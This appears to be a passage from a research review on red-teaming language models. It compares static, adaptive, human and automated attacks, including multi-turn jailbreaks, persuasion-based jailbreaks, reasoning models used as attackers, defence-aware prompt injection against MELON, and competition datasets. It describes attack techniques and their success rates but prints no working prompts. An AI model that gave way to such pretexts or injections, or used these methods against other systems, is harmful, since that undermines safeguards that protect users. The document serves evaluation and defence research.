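An attacker adapts within a conversation by choosing each message based on the last reply, for example by returning to a safer subject if that reply was hesitant. Between attempts, an attacker adapts by starting again with a different attack after a failure. An attacker who knows how a defence works can design an attack around it before making any attempt. Attackers who share their findings can build on each other's successes and avoid approaches that failed. Over months, attackers can also respond to the developer's fixes by looking for new weaknesses.

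| Kind of adaptation | Static suite | Search program | Trained attacker | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a conversation | No | Some do | Some do | Yes |
| Between attempts | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| To a known defence | Only if someone wrote its prompts for that defence | If its instructions describe the defence | If it trains against the defence or gets a description | If they get a description or work it out |
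| Between attackers | Contains old findings but adds none | If separate runs share results | If separate runs share notes or training | Yes, unless the rules prevent it |
| Over months | Only if someone updates it | If someone reruns it on new versions | If someone keeps training it | Yes |

What an attack program can do depends largely on how its designers set it up. Nasr and colleagues gave their reinforcement-learning attacker the section of each defence paper that explained how the defence worked. When GPT-Red attacked a programming agent in ten data-theft scenarios, it could choose which scenario to attack and use lessons from one in the next.

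People can adapt in all five ways, but test conditions often prevent them from doing so. Scale AI's red teamers did not know what others had tried, and participants in Nasr and colleagues' competition did not know which defences they faced, or whether there were any.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks on the same targets

Nasr and colleagues report that Spotlighting, the defence that marks trusted text, let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the search program's. Fixed attacks had a published success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist prompt injections, while the search program succeeded in 96% of scenarios. In the detailed results, however, the fixed attack is a single template, and the last column leaves out scenarios in which the search program failed.

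| Model | Added defence | Fixed attack | Search program | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| MetaSecAlign | None | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| MetaSecAlign | Spotlighting | 1% | 99% | 37 |

The 1% figure for Spotlighting comes from adding it to MetaSecAlign, which already resisted the template. The figure therefore doesn't measure the effect of Spotlighting alone, even against the fixed attack. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the fixed attack's success only from 30% to 28%.

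The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without any of the seven added defences. Against the same eight set-ups, the search program succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time. A developer who ran only the fixed attack therefore could not have learned which of these defences helped, or that GPT-5 Mini needed any.

The search program could also make up to 800 attempts, so learning doesn't explain the whole difference. Against Gemini with Spotlighting, it typically succeeded after 14 queries, when it had seen the results of only about one round of eight candidates. Writing an attack for the particular scenario and having a few tries was probably enough there. Against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, it usually took until about the tenth round, so it had much more chance to learn from earlier results.

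Describing the defence to the search program also made its attacks more successful. MELON runs an agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same action again, the planted text must have caused it, so MELON raises an alarm. On Llama 3.3 70B, the fixed attack succeeded 23% of the time. The search program reached 76% without any information about MELON and 95% with a full description, because it then wrote instructions that took effect only in the first run. Results varied a lot between runs, so the 19-point gain is only a rough estimate of the description's effect.

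#### New attacks on an improved model

People produced a similar jump in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST and was then called the US AI Safety Institute. It tested agents running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known prompt injections much better than the previous version.

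Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed new attacks using some of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office, then tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest old attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments.

The red teamers adapted these attacks while writing them, but the finished attacks were as fixed as the old ones. A static suite recently written for a particular model can therefore be a hard test for a while, but developers can train on it, and the next model may have different weaknesses.

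In another test, CAISI repeated the same attacks 25 times on five attacker goals. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80% because the agent's responses varied between attempts. Repetition alone produced this increase, so comparing one fixed attempt with hundreds of adaptive ones exaggerates how much learning from the target's responses helps.

### The same number of tries, with and without learning

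Wallace and colleagues compared independent and sequential attempts fairly by allowing the same number of tries in each condition. Their attacker was an internal OpenAI model without safety training, not GPT-Red, and they prompted it without training it further. It had to write a message that would make a GPT-5-series model break a higher-priority instruction. It made its tries independently in one condition, while in the other it could study the result of each try before writing the next.

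Both methods broke more cases as the number of queries grew. The sequential attacker broke more than the other method with the same number of queries, and its advantage was clearest when there were many. Wallace and colleagues show this only in a graph, so the size of the effect is hard to state precisely.

The experiment rules out volume as the explanation, but it doesn't show what the attacker learnt from. A sequential attacker sees its own earlier drafts as well as the target's responses, so it may do better partly by not repeating itself. Researchers could check this by showing the attacker only its drafts. OpenAI's tool can also give the attacker richer feedback than an outsider would get.

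In the copy of Gray Swan's competition, GPT-Red also succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 with the same number of queries. GPT-Red's training may have taught it to use the target's responses better or to write better first attempts.

### Do conversations build, or do they just allow more tries?

Most of the successful attacks by Scale AI's red teamers took more than one turn. The earlier turns may have made the model more willing to answer the last one. Or each turn may just have been another chance to succeed, in which case a five-turn conversation would work little better than five separate messages.

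*AutoAdv* (2025) reports that its automated attacker succeeded 35% of the time with one turn and 86% within five, and attributes the increase to gradual build-up over the conversation. But five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance, would succeed at least once 88% of the time. Five real single-message attempts would succeed less often, since some requests are harder than others, but the gap between 35% and 86% still isn't evidence that the conversation itself helped.

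#### Comparisons that limit the number of tries

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Turns Matter*, compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks with roughly the same number of calls to the target. These are some of their results on HarmBench requests:

| Attack | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo (single-turn) | 71.1% | 46.5% | 3.8% |
| Crescendo (multi-turn) | 64.2% | 22.6% | 10.7% |
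| ActorAttack (multi-turn) | 34.6% | 29.6% | 40.9% |

On the first two models, the single-turn attack succeeded more often than both conversational attacks. On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the single-turn attack almost always failed, while ActorAttack succeeded on two in five requests. Conversational attacks may help most against models that have learnt to refuse single-message attacks, though three models are too few to be sure.

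When gpt-oss-20b refused in the first two turns, the attack rarely recovered, whereas attacks on Qwen often could. The gpt-oss-20b result is hard to reconcile with the idea that turns are just extra tries. If each turn were an independent chance, an early refusal would not make later turns less likely to succeed.

For some multi-turn attacks, though, extra tries account for much of the success. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) limited five multi-turn attacks to ten exchanges and did not let them start over. X-Teaming normally restarts with new strategies, and its success rate against GPT-5 fell from 56.6% to 31.8%. Crescendo's stayed at about 24%. The choice of judge mattered even more for Foot-in-the-Door, which scored 65.4% under this limit by its own judge but 7.6% when three judges had to agree.

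#### The same content as a message and as a dialogue

Holding the content fixed and changing only its form is a cleaner way to test whether the turns of a conversation build on each other. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) compared three versions of each request: the bare request, the request with a long background story in one message, and the same material written as a dialogue. On a strict standard of success, the bare request worked 9% of the time, the single message 29%, and the dialogue much more often than either.

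The attacker wrote both sides of this dialogue in advance, so had no replies from the target to learn from and no extra turns in which to try again. The result is therefore evidence that conversational form matters in itself. It applies less directly to someone using a chat window, who normally cannot write the model's side of the exchange.

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) suggests why. It used probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to distinguish harmful from harmless exchanges. The probes were more than 99% accurate on single-turn examples not used in training. But after a full Crescendo conversation, the model's internal activity looked more like that of a harmless exchange than it did when the model was given only the final message. Circuit breakers, the kind of defence behind RR, react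 to internal signs of harmful content, so the paper offers this as a possible explanation for why a conversation gets past them. The activity may, however, accompany the model's compliance without causing it.

#### Which turns an attack needs

An attack can build over several turns without adapting to the target's replies. *SEMA* (2026) trains an attacker to write all its turns in advance and reports a higher success rate on the first attempt than the other methods it tested. However, in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, Crescendo and X-Teaming were the strongest of five attacks under equal conditions. Both wrote each message after reading the previous reply, while the other three attacks planned theirs ahead. Reading replies seems to help attackers that have not been trained for the task, but a well-trained attacker can apparently succeed without doing so.

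He et al. tested how much each turn contributes by removing one earlier turn from a successful attack and having the target answer the final message again. The attack failed for 47.1% of the removed turns and still worked for the other 52.9%. The 47.1% probably overstates how many turns were needed, because the target would sometimes have refused even if it had answered the complete conversation again. But the 52.9% may also overstate how many were unnecessary, because if two turns do the same job, the attack can still work when either one is removed alone.

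Wei, Lee and Erichson (*Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, 2026) instead cut turns from the beginning of successful attacks and reran the rest in a new conversation. On average, about half of the attacker's messages were enough to get equally far. Their averages imply that the last message alone was enough in 54% of two-turn X-Teaming attacks and 64% of two-turn attacks with another method, TROJail. These shares may be somewhat inflated, because a shortened attack could succeed through a lucky reply.

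Wei and colleagues point out that the attacker may have needed the early turns to discover the later ones. An attacker might ask three exploratory questions, learn from the third answer which framing the model accepts, and then need only two messages to use it. The three questions would be useless in a replay because they served only to find the framing.

Old turns can even make an attack less likely to succeed. When five-turn X-Teaming attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna failed, continuing the same conversations for five more turns raised the overall success rate from 13.8% to 22.0%. Going back instead to the most promising point and keeping only the messages needed to reach it raised the rate to 33.9%, though the comparison is not quite equal because finding those messages takes extra queries. A person who opens a new chat and repeats only what worked does much the same thing.

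This evidence suggests that attacks do gain from building on earlier turns in a conversation, most clearly against models that reliably refuse single messages. But many published comparisons also count the benefit of extra tries as a benefit of conversation. Developers' automated tests should therefore include real conversations and give single-message attacks the same number of queries. Otherwise, developers can't tell whether a model is weak in long conversations or the attacker had more chances.

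### Sharing findings and keeping up with defences

Sharing attacks is useful only if an attack that works for one person also works elsewhere. Researchers replayed successful attacks from Gray Swan's competition on other models and scenarios, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that some families of attack worked on many of them. Attacks that had broken the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but attacks that had broken weaker models were not especially likely to work on robust ones. One skilled attacker who breaks a strong model can therefore give others an attack that works on several weaker ones. These results don't show how much faster a group would break a model if its members shared attacks.

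OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May to August 2025. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards after each round, and UK AISI attacked them again. The testers used both manual and automated attacks and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that CAISI and UK AISI also attacked several successive versions of Anthropic's filters.

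UK AISI could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors and use models without some of their safeguards, and OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers. Towards the end of testing, they still found universal attacks, but only with sophisticated techniques and after triggering many moderation flags. An ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finding one. An adaptive attacker learns by failing repeatedly, and the company can see those failures, so an adaptive test that doesn't penalize failure may overstate the risk on a closely monitored service.

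Patience also matters. In July 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The testers first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless, but after more analysis they combined the flaws with a prompt injection, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A program that scored each flaw separately and dropped those that achieved nothing would have missed this attack. However, the testers had used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws, so the success was not purely human.

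### How much of the human advantage adaptivity explains

People and the search program both attempted 29 of the scenarios, which allows a rough comparison. Nasr and colleagues report that the static attack broke none of these, the search program 20, the best individual about 22 and the crowd all 29. An adaptive program therefore closed nearly the whole gap between the static attack and the best individual, though its 800 queries per scenario explain part of that gain.

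Adaptivity probably explains much less of the crowd's lead over the program, because both could revise their attempts. Inside knowledge is also an unlikely explanation, because the participants had no description of the defences, and so is sharing, because Nasr and colleagues describe them as working independently. People may have learnt more from each response than the program did, but the crowd's size and variety could explain its lead even if they didn't.

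The programs in the Scale AI study could not hold conversations, as the human red teamers could. Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that Crescendo, a program that can converse, would still not have matched the people. With a generous budget, Crescendo succeeded on 52.8% of HarmBench requests against Llama 3 8B without special defences, when three judges had to agree. Scale AI's red teamers succeeded on 51.7% to 87.9% of requests against defended versions of that model. The requests and judges differed, so a gap of a few points means little, but people exceeded Crescendo's rate by more than 17 points against three of the four defences, despite facing harder targets.

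A program can make up for being worse at conversation by learning more between attempts. The reinforcement-learning attacker that later broke circuit breakers on every HarmBench test had 32 five-round sessions per request. It received a score after every round, based partly on token probabilities, and was trained on the results so that it could use what it had learnt in later sessions. A human red teamer with 30 minutes and a chat window could not have worked this way.

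## Social strategy: persuasion, pretext and rapport

Scale AI's red teamers seem to have done better than even Crescendo, a program that can hold a conversation, so part of their advantage may have come from what they said. People practice persuading each other all their lives, and language models learn from text that people wrote, so the same skills may well work on models.

An attacker using social strategy changes who appears to be asking, why, or what the user and model seem to have already agreed. The wording of the request can stay the same. A user might claim to be a nurse, say that the answer is for a safety course, or point out that the model just helped with a similar question.

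A cipher only disguises the text of a request, but some attacks also supply a pretext. Several of Scale AI's red teamers relied on a game in which the model was supposed to respond in the opposite way from normal. Li and colleagues class this as fiction, and it does supply a pretext, since the answer is only part of a game. But it can also disguise the request, if the attacker asks for something harmless and the rule reverses it. A tester could check whether the pretext matters by giving the model the rule without the game. If that worked just as well, the attack would be a disguise.

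A multi-turn attack isn't necessarily social either. Salespeople and charities often start with a small request and follow it with a larger one, because people like to act consistently with what they have already done. When this works on a model, the earlier agreement may have helped, or the attacker may just have benefited from another turn. Replacing the first request with an unrelated one would help tell which, because it removes the earlier agreement but keeps the number of turns the same.

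### The red teamers' tactics

Li and colleagues sort the tactics into seven classes. The last column applies the definition above and is not part of their scheme.

| Class | What the attacker does | Social strategy? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Asks openly | No |
| Echoing | Asks the model to repeat or expand on a harmful statement | Mostly not |
| Hidden intention | Asks a series of questions that seem harmless one by one | Partly |
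| Injection | Dictates what the reply must contain, or gives the model permission to break a rule | Partly |
| Obfuscation | Buries or disguises the harmful part | No |
| Output format | Asks for a particular form or style | No |
| Request framing | Presents the request as fictional, urgent, emotional or a piece of code | Mostly |

Red teamers named one main tactic for each successful attack. Li and colleagues chart how often each tactic was named, and they single out obfuscation, hidden intention and direct requests as effective against all the defences. Obfuscation and direct requests involve no social strategy, and hidden intention involves it only in part. However, a red teamer who posed as a researcher and also replaced a dangerous word with a harmless one could record only one of these tactics, so the chart probably misses a good deal of social strategy.

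In an optional survey, red teamers recommended acting innocent, appealing to authority and claiming an educational purpose against LAT. Acting innocent also worked against RR, where aggressive tactics were close to useless, but most of the advice about RR was to replace the words that triggered its defence. Fictional framing, usually a popular tactic, did little against RMU, the model that had unlearned dangerous biology. One person found Cygnet unusually resistant to persuasion, while another found that direct requests worked extremely well on it.

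Pretexts were therefore one technique among several, and much of the skill lay in finding out which technique worked against a given defence. One red teamer had another language model write fake scholarly articles to show to Cygnet. Using a model to help with an attack may be common. *Summon a demon and bind it*, a study of people who attack language models, describes an experiment by Yu and colleagues with 92 participants. Their eight approaches included role-play and disguised intent, and three of the others used a model to help design the attack.

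### Persuasion as a recipe

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) automated persuasion in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*. They compiled 40 techniques from research in psychology, marketing and other fields, including logical argument, expert endorsement, compliments, time pressure, threats and false promises. They then trained GPT-3.5 on no more than 230 examples to reword any harmful request using a named technique.

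Within ten trials, the program succeeded on over 92% of requests against Llama 2 7B Chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A reply counted as a success only if a GPT-4 judge gave it the top score. The program could try another technique when one failed, so the 92% reflects repetition as well as persuasion.

Other researchers have since built on this method. *Iterative Prompting with Persuasion Skills in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained on 520 harmful requests that had been reworded with the five most effective techniques. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) uses a model without safety training to write several versions of each request, each based on a different principle of persuasion. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) classifies persuasion as its own family of jailbreaks. A developer can therefore generate persuasive prompts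 for an automated test cheaply.

The 92% figure covers three models that are now several generations old, so it says little about current ones.

### Removing the social content

Testing whether persuasion itself helps requires comparing a persuasive request with a similar one without the persuasion, and giving both the same number of tries. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) made almost exactly this comparison in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make six regulated substances. For each of seven principles of persuasion, they wrote one prompt that used the principle and a control of similar length, tone and context that did not. They ran each combination of model, substance and prompt 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

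| Principle | What the persuasive version changes | Compliance with control | Compliance with persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous expert asks, instead of a stranger | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | The model has just answered an easier, related question | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | The user praises the model | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user has gone to more trouble for the model | 24% | 31% |
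| Scarcity | Time is running out | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | Other people often ask the same thing | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | A relative asks, instead of a stranger | 23% | 45% |
| All seven | | 35.3% | 51.3% |

Commitment has the largest effect, but it is also the only pair in which the persuasive version had an extra turn. The earlier answer might have helped by putting relevant chemistry into the conversation, whether or not it created a sense of agreement. In the published examples of the other six pairs, both versions are single messages, so extra tries or turns can't explain the difference. Persuasion raised compliance by about 12 percentage points on average across these six.

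Judging by the published examples, the control for commitment was the bare question, and the models complied with it 47% of the time. They complied less often with the persuasive versions for four of the seven principles: authority, liking, reciprocity and unity. The experiment shows that the details of a story can matter a lot, but an attacker would apparently have done better by asking the bare question than by telling a story based on any of those four.

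Meincke and colleagues also chose substances that the models neither always refused nor always helped with in a pilot. A small push can make the most difference on these requests. It might have no effect on requests that a model refuses every time, which are often the ones that worry developers most.

Newer models seem harder to persuade. In the preliminary study, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), persuasion raised the compliance of GPT-4o mini, a small model that does not reason before answering, from 33.4% to 72.1%. That is a rise of 39 percentage points, compared with 16 in the later study. The later models' reasoning sometimes mentioned that the user was trying to flatter them. But the earlier study also used an easier request, to insult the user, so differences between the models may not explain the whole gap.

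### Reasoning models as persuaders

All these prompts were fixed in advance, whereas a person can change a pretext when the model objects to it. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, *Nature Communications*, 2026) tested whether models can do this too. The four attackers, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B, were reasoning models, which write out a plan before each message. Each attacker tried 70 harmful requests on each of nine target models, with ten turns per request and no human help after the initial instructions.

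The headline success rate is 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests. A request counted as a success if any of the four attackers got a reply with the top score of 5 from any of the nine targets, so each request had 36 conversations in which to succeed. This is even more lenient than collective success, which pools attackers but not targets, though a score of 5 required instructions detailed enough for a layperson to follow.

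The results vary widely between models. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one target on 90% of the requests, while Qwen3 did so on 12.9%. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring answer to 90% of the requests when all four attackers had tried, GPT-4o to 61.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet to 2.9% (two of 70). Someone who read only the headline result could wrongly think that Claude 4 Sonnet had almost no defence against these attacks.

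#### Which persuasive moves they used

Hagendorff and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash label the persuasive moves in each attacking message, which could contain several. Flattery or rapport-building appeared in 84.8% of cases, an educational or research purpose in 68.6%, a hypothetical situation in 65.7% and dense technical jargon in 44.4%.

These figures show only what the attackers tried, so we can't infer what worked. Flattery was the most common move, but praise had one of the smallest effects in the experiment by Meincke and colleagues. The attackers probably flattered so much because they had been told to. Their instructions, published in the preprint by Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), listed flattery, educational purposes and hypothetical scenarios among the methods to use, and the attackers showed little creativity beyond that list.

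In a control experiment, Hagendorff and colleagues gave the same instructions, including the list, to DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before it writes. It attacked all nine targets with a random subset of the requests, but only four of the targets' 900 replies got the top score. How an attacker carries out a social strategy evidently matters a great deal. The comparison doesn't show how much the social content contributed, because attackers that reason first could also differ from DeepSeek-V3 in how they broke up a request or followed up a partial answer.

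In another control, the researchers put each request directly to the targets, which rarely gave harmful answers. This control removed the persuasion, the conversation and the repeated attempts together, so it cannot answer the same question either.

Qwen3's failures were partly social. It often told the target which questions it planned to ask or explained its strategy, although its instructions said not to, and it sometimes dropped its role as attacker and tried to prevent the jailbreak. A human attacker would be unlikely to make either mistake. But the other three automated attackers mostly avoided them too, so they don't seem to be a general weakness of automated attacks.

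### Giving an attacker an identity

An automated attacker can also pose as someone with a particular role. Hagendorff and colleagues suggested in their instructions that the attackers impersonate a researcher or an official, but let them decide when to do so. The study therefore doesn't show whether an assumed identity made them more successful.

In matched prompts, changing the person who asks from a stranger to a relative nearly doubled compliance, from 23% to 45%, and changing the stranger to a famous expert raised it from 25% to 35%. A test that uses only an anonymous user or a single persona could miss some of these failures. But both prompts mention the identity only once, in a single message. A person who claims to be a nurse may have to answer follow-up questions as a nurse would, and neither study measures how well a program can sustain that role.

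To measure how an attacker's background affects its success, researchers could give one attacker model several backgrounds, each with a job, a reason for asking and some relevant knowledge. They would then compare its success with how well it does under a neutral description, using the same requests and number of turns. Some backgrounds should be irrelevant to the request, because a longer description might change the attacker's behaviour whatever it contains.

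### Are people better at this?

The case for a human advantage rests mainly on the Scale AI study, in which people used pretexts in conversation and the programs could not converse at all. GPT-Red's limited training on conversations also gives the case some support. Neither directly shows that people are better at persuading a model.

There is a good deal of evidence that models can persuade people. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, write that models are already more persuasive than humans in many domains. They also found that many leading models would readily try to persuade someone to believe a conspiracy theory or support terrorism when asked, so unwillingness may not limit such models much.

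How far this carries over to attacks on models is uncertain, because a target model may respond to different things than a person does. Talking someone out of a false belief may depend on producing relevant facts quickly, which language models do well, while getting a model to break its rules may depend more on finding a framing that its safety training missed. The success of DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini suggests that models can find such framings too, at least against many of the models available in 2025. But no people attacked the same targets in that study, so it doesn't show whether people or models are better at this.

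A fair test would give people and a program the same targets, requests and number of turns, and forbid half the people and half the program's runs from inventing an identity, a reason or an earlier agreement. If the ban reduced the people's successes more than the program's, social strategy would explain part of the human advantage. A similar reduction in both would mean that the advantage came from something else.

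On present evidence, social strategy helps some attacks succeed, but it probably doesn't explain why people did better than programs. Programs can apply the known techniques, and the red teamers often succeeded without them. People may still be better at inventing pretexts, since the reasoning models mostly kept to the ones in their instructions. Any particular pretext may not give people an advantage for long, because a developer who learns of it can add it to those instructions.

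## Human transcripts as reference data

Developers can use transcripts to learn about new pretexts and how often people succeed with any kind of attack. A transcript is the full record of one attacker's attempts on a scenario, including failures. Several groups have collected human attacks on a large scale, but most of the collections lack something a developer would need to check an automated test against them.

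### The main collections

Two large collections of human attacks date from 2023. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition in which more than 2,800 people tried to make a language model print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. In each of ten challenges, the model had instructions for an ordinary task, such as translation, and the entrant's text filled a gap in those instructions. A simple program could check for success by searching the output for the phrase or key.

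*Tensor Trust* (Toyer and colleagues, 2023) presents a browser game with an equally simple test. Players write instructions that should stop a model from granting access to anyone without a code, then attack other players' instructions without seeing them. According to *What Victims Take Away* (2026), the game showed players the text and outcome of every attack on their own account, and its designers expected them to reuse the attacks that worked. Its records are therefore useful for studying how attacks spread, but two players who send the same attack may not have thought of it independently. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the target of 78% of the attacks, so the records provide little evidence about current models.

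Li and colleagues published successful conversations by Scale AI's red teamers. For each one, they included the main tactic, the time taken, the randomness setting and the red teamer's comments. They left out the failed attempts, all the model's replies, and many conversations about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

The largest recent collections come from two competitions that Gray Swan AI ran in 2025.

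| | HackAPrompt, 2023 | Scale AI, 2024 | Agent competition, spring 2025 | Indirect injection competition, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | More than 2,800 entrants | At least six professionals per defence | Almost 2,000 entrants | 464 entrants |
| Size | About 600,000 prompts | 537 successful conversations | About 1.8 million attempts | 271,588 attempts |
| Targets | GPT-3, ChatGPT and FlanT5-XXL | A small open model with several defences | Agents on 22 models | Agents on 13 models |
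| Reward | $37,500 in prizes | Professional work | $171,800 in prizes | $40,000 in prizes |
| What outsiders can get | The prompts, most of them anonymous | The attackers' messages, on application | Tests against a private set of attacks | 95 attacks, and tests against a larger private set |

Chat logs would be the best guide to what ordinary users do, but outsiders rarely see them. Schulhoff and colleagues mention a study by Shen and colleagues of 6,387 prompts from four online platforms. People who share jailbreaks have little reason to post their failures, so such a set is better evidence of tactics than of success rates. A company that runs a chatbot also has records of the failures, but it has to find the attacks among far more harmless conversations, and some attacks look like ordinary questions.

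### Two competitions against agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the spring competition. It had 44 scenarios, each with an agent, its tools, a set of rules and a goal for the attacker that would break those rules. In one scenario, an agent working as a medical clerk can look up 100 patients but may discuss only the current user's records, and the attacker has to obtain another patient's. Attackers messaged some agents directly and planted text in material that other agents read. An automated judge scored the attempts, and staff at UK AISI ruled on appeals.

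About 62,000 attempts, or 3.4%, succeeded. Per-attempt success rates ranged from 1.47% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning to 6.49% on Llama 3.3 70B (Gray Swan, 2025). But entrants successfully attacked every model in every scenario, so their collective success rate was 100% for every model.

The best individuals came close to that. The top five each had 924 "unique breaks". If a unique break is a distinct combination of model and scenario, each of them broke at least 95% of the 968 possible combinations. They may have run out of targets that counted, since 924 is exactly 21 models times 44 scenarios. Results this close to the maximum don't help compare models or skilled attackers, but the per-attempt rates still differ by a factor of four.

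Zou and colleagues also selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. One attack per scenario broke between 20% and 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attacks per scenario broke nearly all of them on most models. These rates apply to an attacker who already has a library of working attacks. An attacker starting without one would need many more attempts.

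Dziemian and colleagues describe the later competition, from which OpenAI took the scenarios for GPT-Red. All the attacks were indirect. In 18 of the 41 scenarios the agent used tools for jobs such as shopping and managing email, in 15 it did programming, and in eight it operated a computer through its screen. Attempts succeeded 4.8% of the time in the tool scenarios, 3.1% in the computer-operation scenarios and 2.5% in the programming scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust model. Only 0.5% of attempts against it succeeded, but people still broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios.

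Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, so people were not running out of working attacks when it ended. A few people also had a large effect on the results. One entrant's template, which told the agent it was in a simulation, produced 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Without that entrant, the group might have looked noticeably weaker.

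### What a transcript has to record

To use human attacks as a reference, a developer needs records of:

- every attempt in order, including abandoned ones, with the target's replies
- the time each attempt took, and when the attacker gave up
- what the attacker could see and change, and any software that helped
- a code that links one person's attempts, and that person's experience
- the exact version of the target, with its instructions, filters and settings
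- the reward and the scoring rules

Each of these is missing from at least one of the collections, and the gaps bias the comparison in different ways.

#### Failures and abandoned attempts

In the HackAPrompt competition, entrants tested prompts in an online playground before submitting them. Of the 41,596 submitted prompts, 83.2% worked, compared with 7.7% of the 560,161 in the playground. A developer who had only the submissions would overestimate how often people's prompts succeed.

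Releasing only successful attempts also distorts which tactics look effective. Dziemian and colleagues had a language model label the tactics in every attempt. Attackers gave the agent a supposedly valid reason for the harmful action in 138,511 attempts, and 3.5% of these succeeded, or roughly 4,800. They imitated the agent's own reasoning in 13,878 attempts, and 4.3% of these succeeded, or roughly 600. Giving a reason would therefore appear about eight times as often in a collection of successes, even though it worked slightly less often per attempt.

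Participants in the competition never submitted about three-quarters of their attempts for judging, and the per-attempt success rates count all of these as failures. Most probably did fail, but the true rates may be somewhat higher.

The organisers also removed repeated attacks on the same model and scenario. This keeps one person's favourite prompt from dominating the data, but it hides how many tries that prompt needed. Many successful attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the models they had originally broken.

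Published results do not always make clear which attempts were counted. Zou and colleagues report an average success rate of 12.7% across all categories of attack, but their totals give a rate of 3.4%. The two figures must measure different things, and comparing a program's per-attempt rate with the 12.7% would make the program look weaker than it is.

#### Time

Li and colleagues recorded how long successful attacks took, but the time people spent on failed attacks matters too. Against RR, for example, a successful attack took 13.9 minutes on average, and people succeeded on about half the requests. If one person had tried each request and every failure had taken the full 30 minutes, people would have spent about 42 minutes for each success. A developer who counted only the time spent on successful attacks would then think people were three times as efficient as they were.

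#### Access and skill

In the late 2025 competition, attackers could read the conversation up to the point where the agent reached their text, and they knew exactly which action it had to take. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off filters where possible. A real attacker would often have to guess the context and get past the filters, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. An attacker who could follow up on the agent's response might do better.

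The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, or roughly 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for each of the others. The overall per-attempt rate therefore mostly reflects those 50 people. Finding out how a typical participant did requires records that link each person's attempts, which HackAPrompt's playground data lacks because the prompts are completely anonymous.

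Records should also show which participants used software. Some HackAPrompt teams built tools to test prompts in bulk and shorten them automatically. If an automated attack does worse than those teams, the gap may be due to their tools rather than human skill.

#### Target version

Gray Swan withheld the names of seven of the 22 models at their developers' request, so outsiders can't rerun the attacks on those models or run an automated attacker against them for comparison.

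The date of an attempt matters even when the model is known. Zou and colleagues warn that the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's o3 may be inflated because the model joined late. By then, people had already spent weeks looking for attacks on the other models. An automated attacker starting from nothing would face a harder task than they did.

#### Reward

GPT-3 received only 10% of the attempts in HackAPrompt, although the organisers had expected most people to attack it. It was the playground's default and had weaker defences than ChatGPT. The organisers think people chose other models because a success on ChatGPT earned double points and FlanT5-XXL had its own cash prize.

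The score also fell with every token in a prompt. Entrants solved nine of the ten challenges within a few days, and nobody solved the tenth. Once a team had solved those nine on ChatGPT, it could improve its score only by shortening its prompts, and prompts did get shorter towards the deadline. An automated attacker trained on these late prompts would learn to be brief, so the test could miss attacks that depend on length, which someone hiding instructions in a web page has plenty of room to use.

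### Contest entrants and criminals

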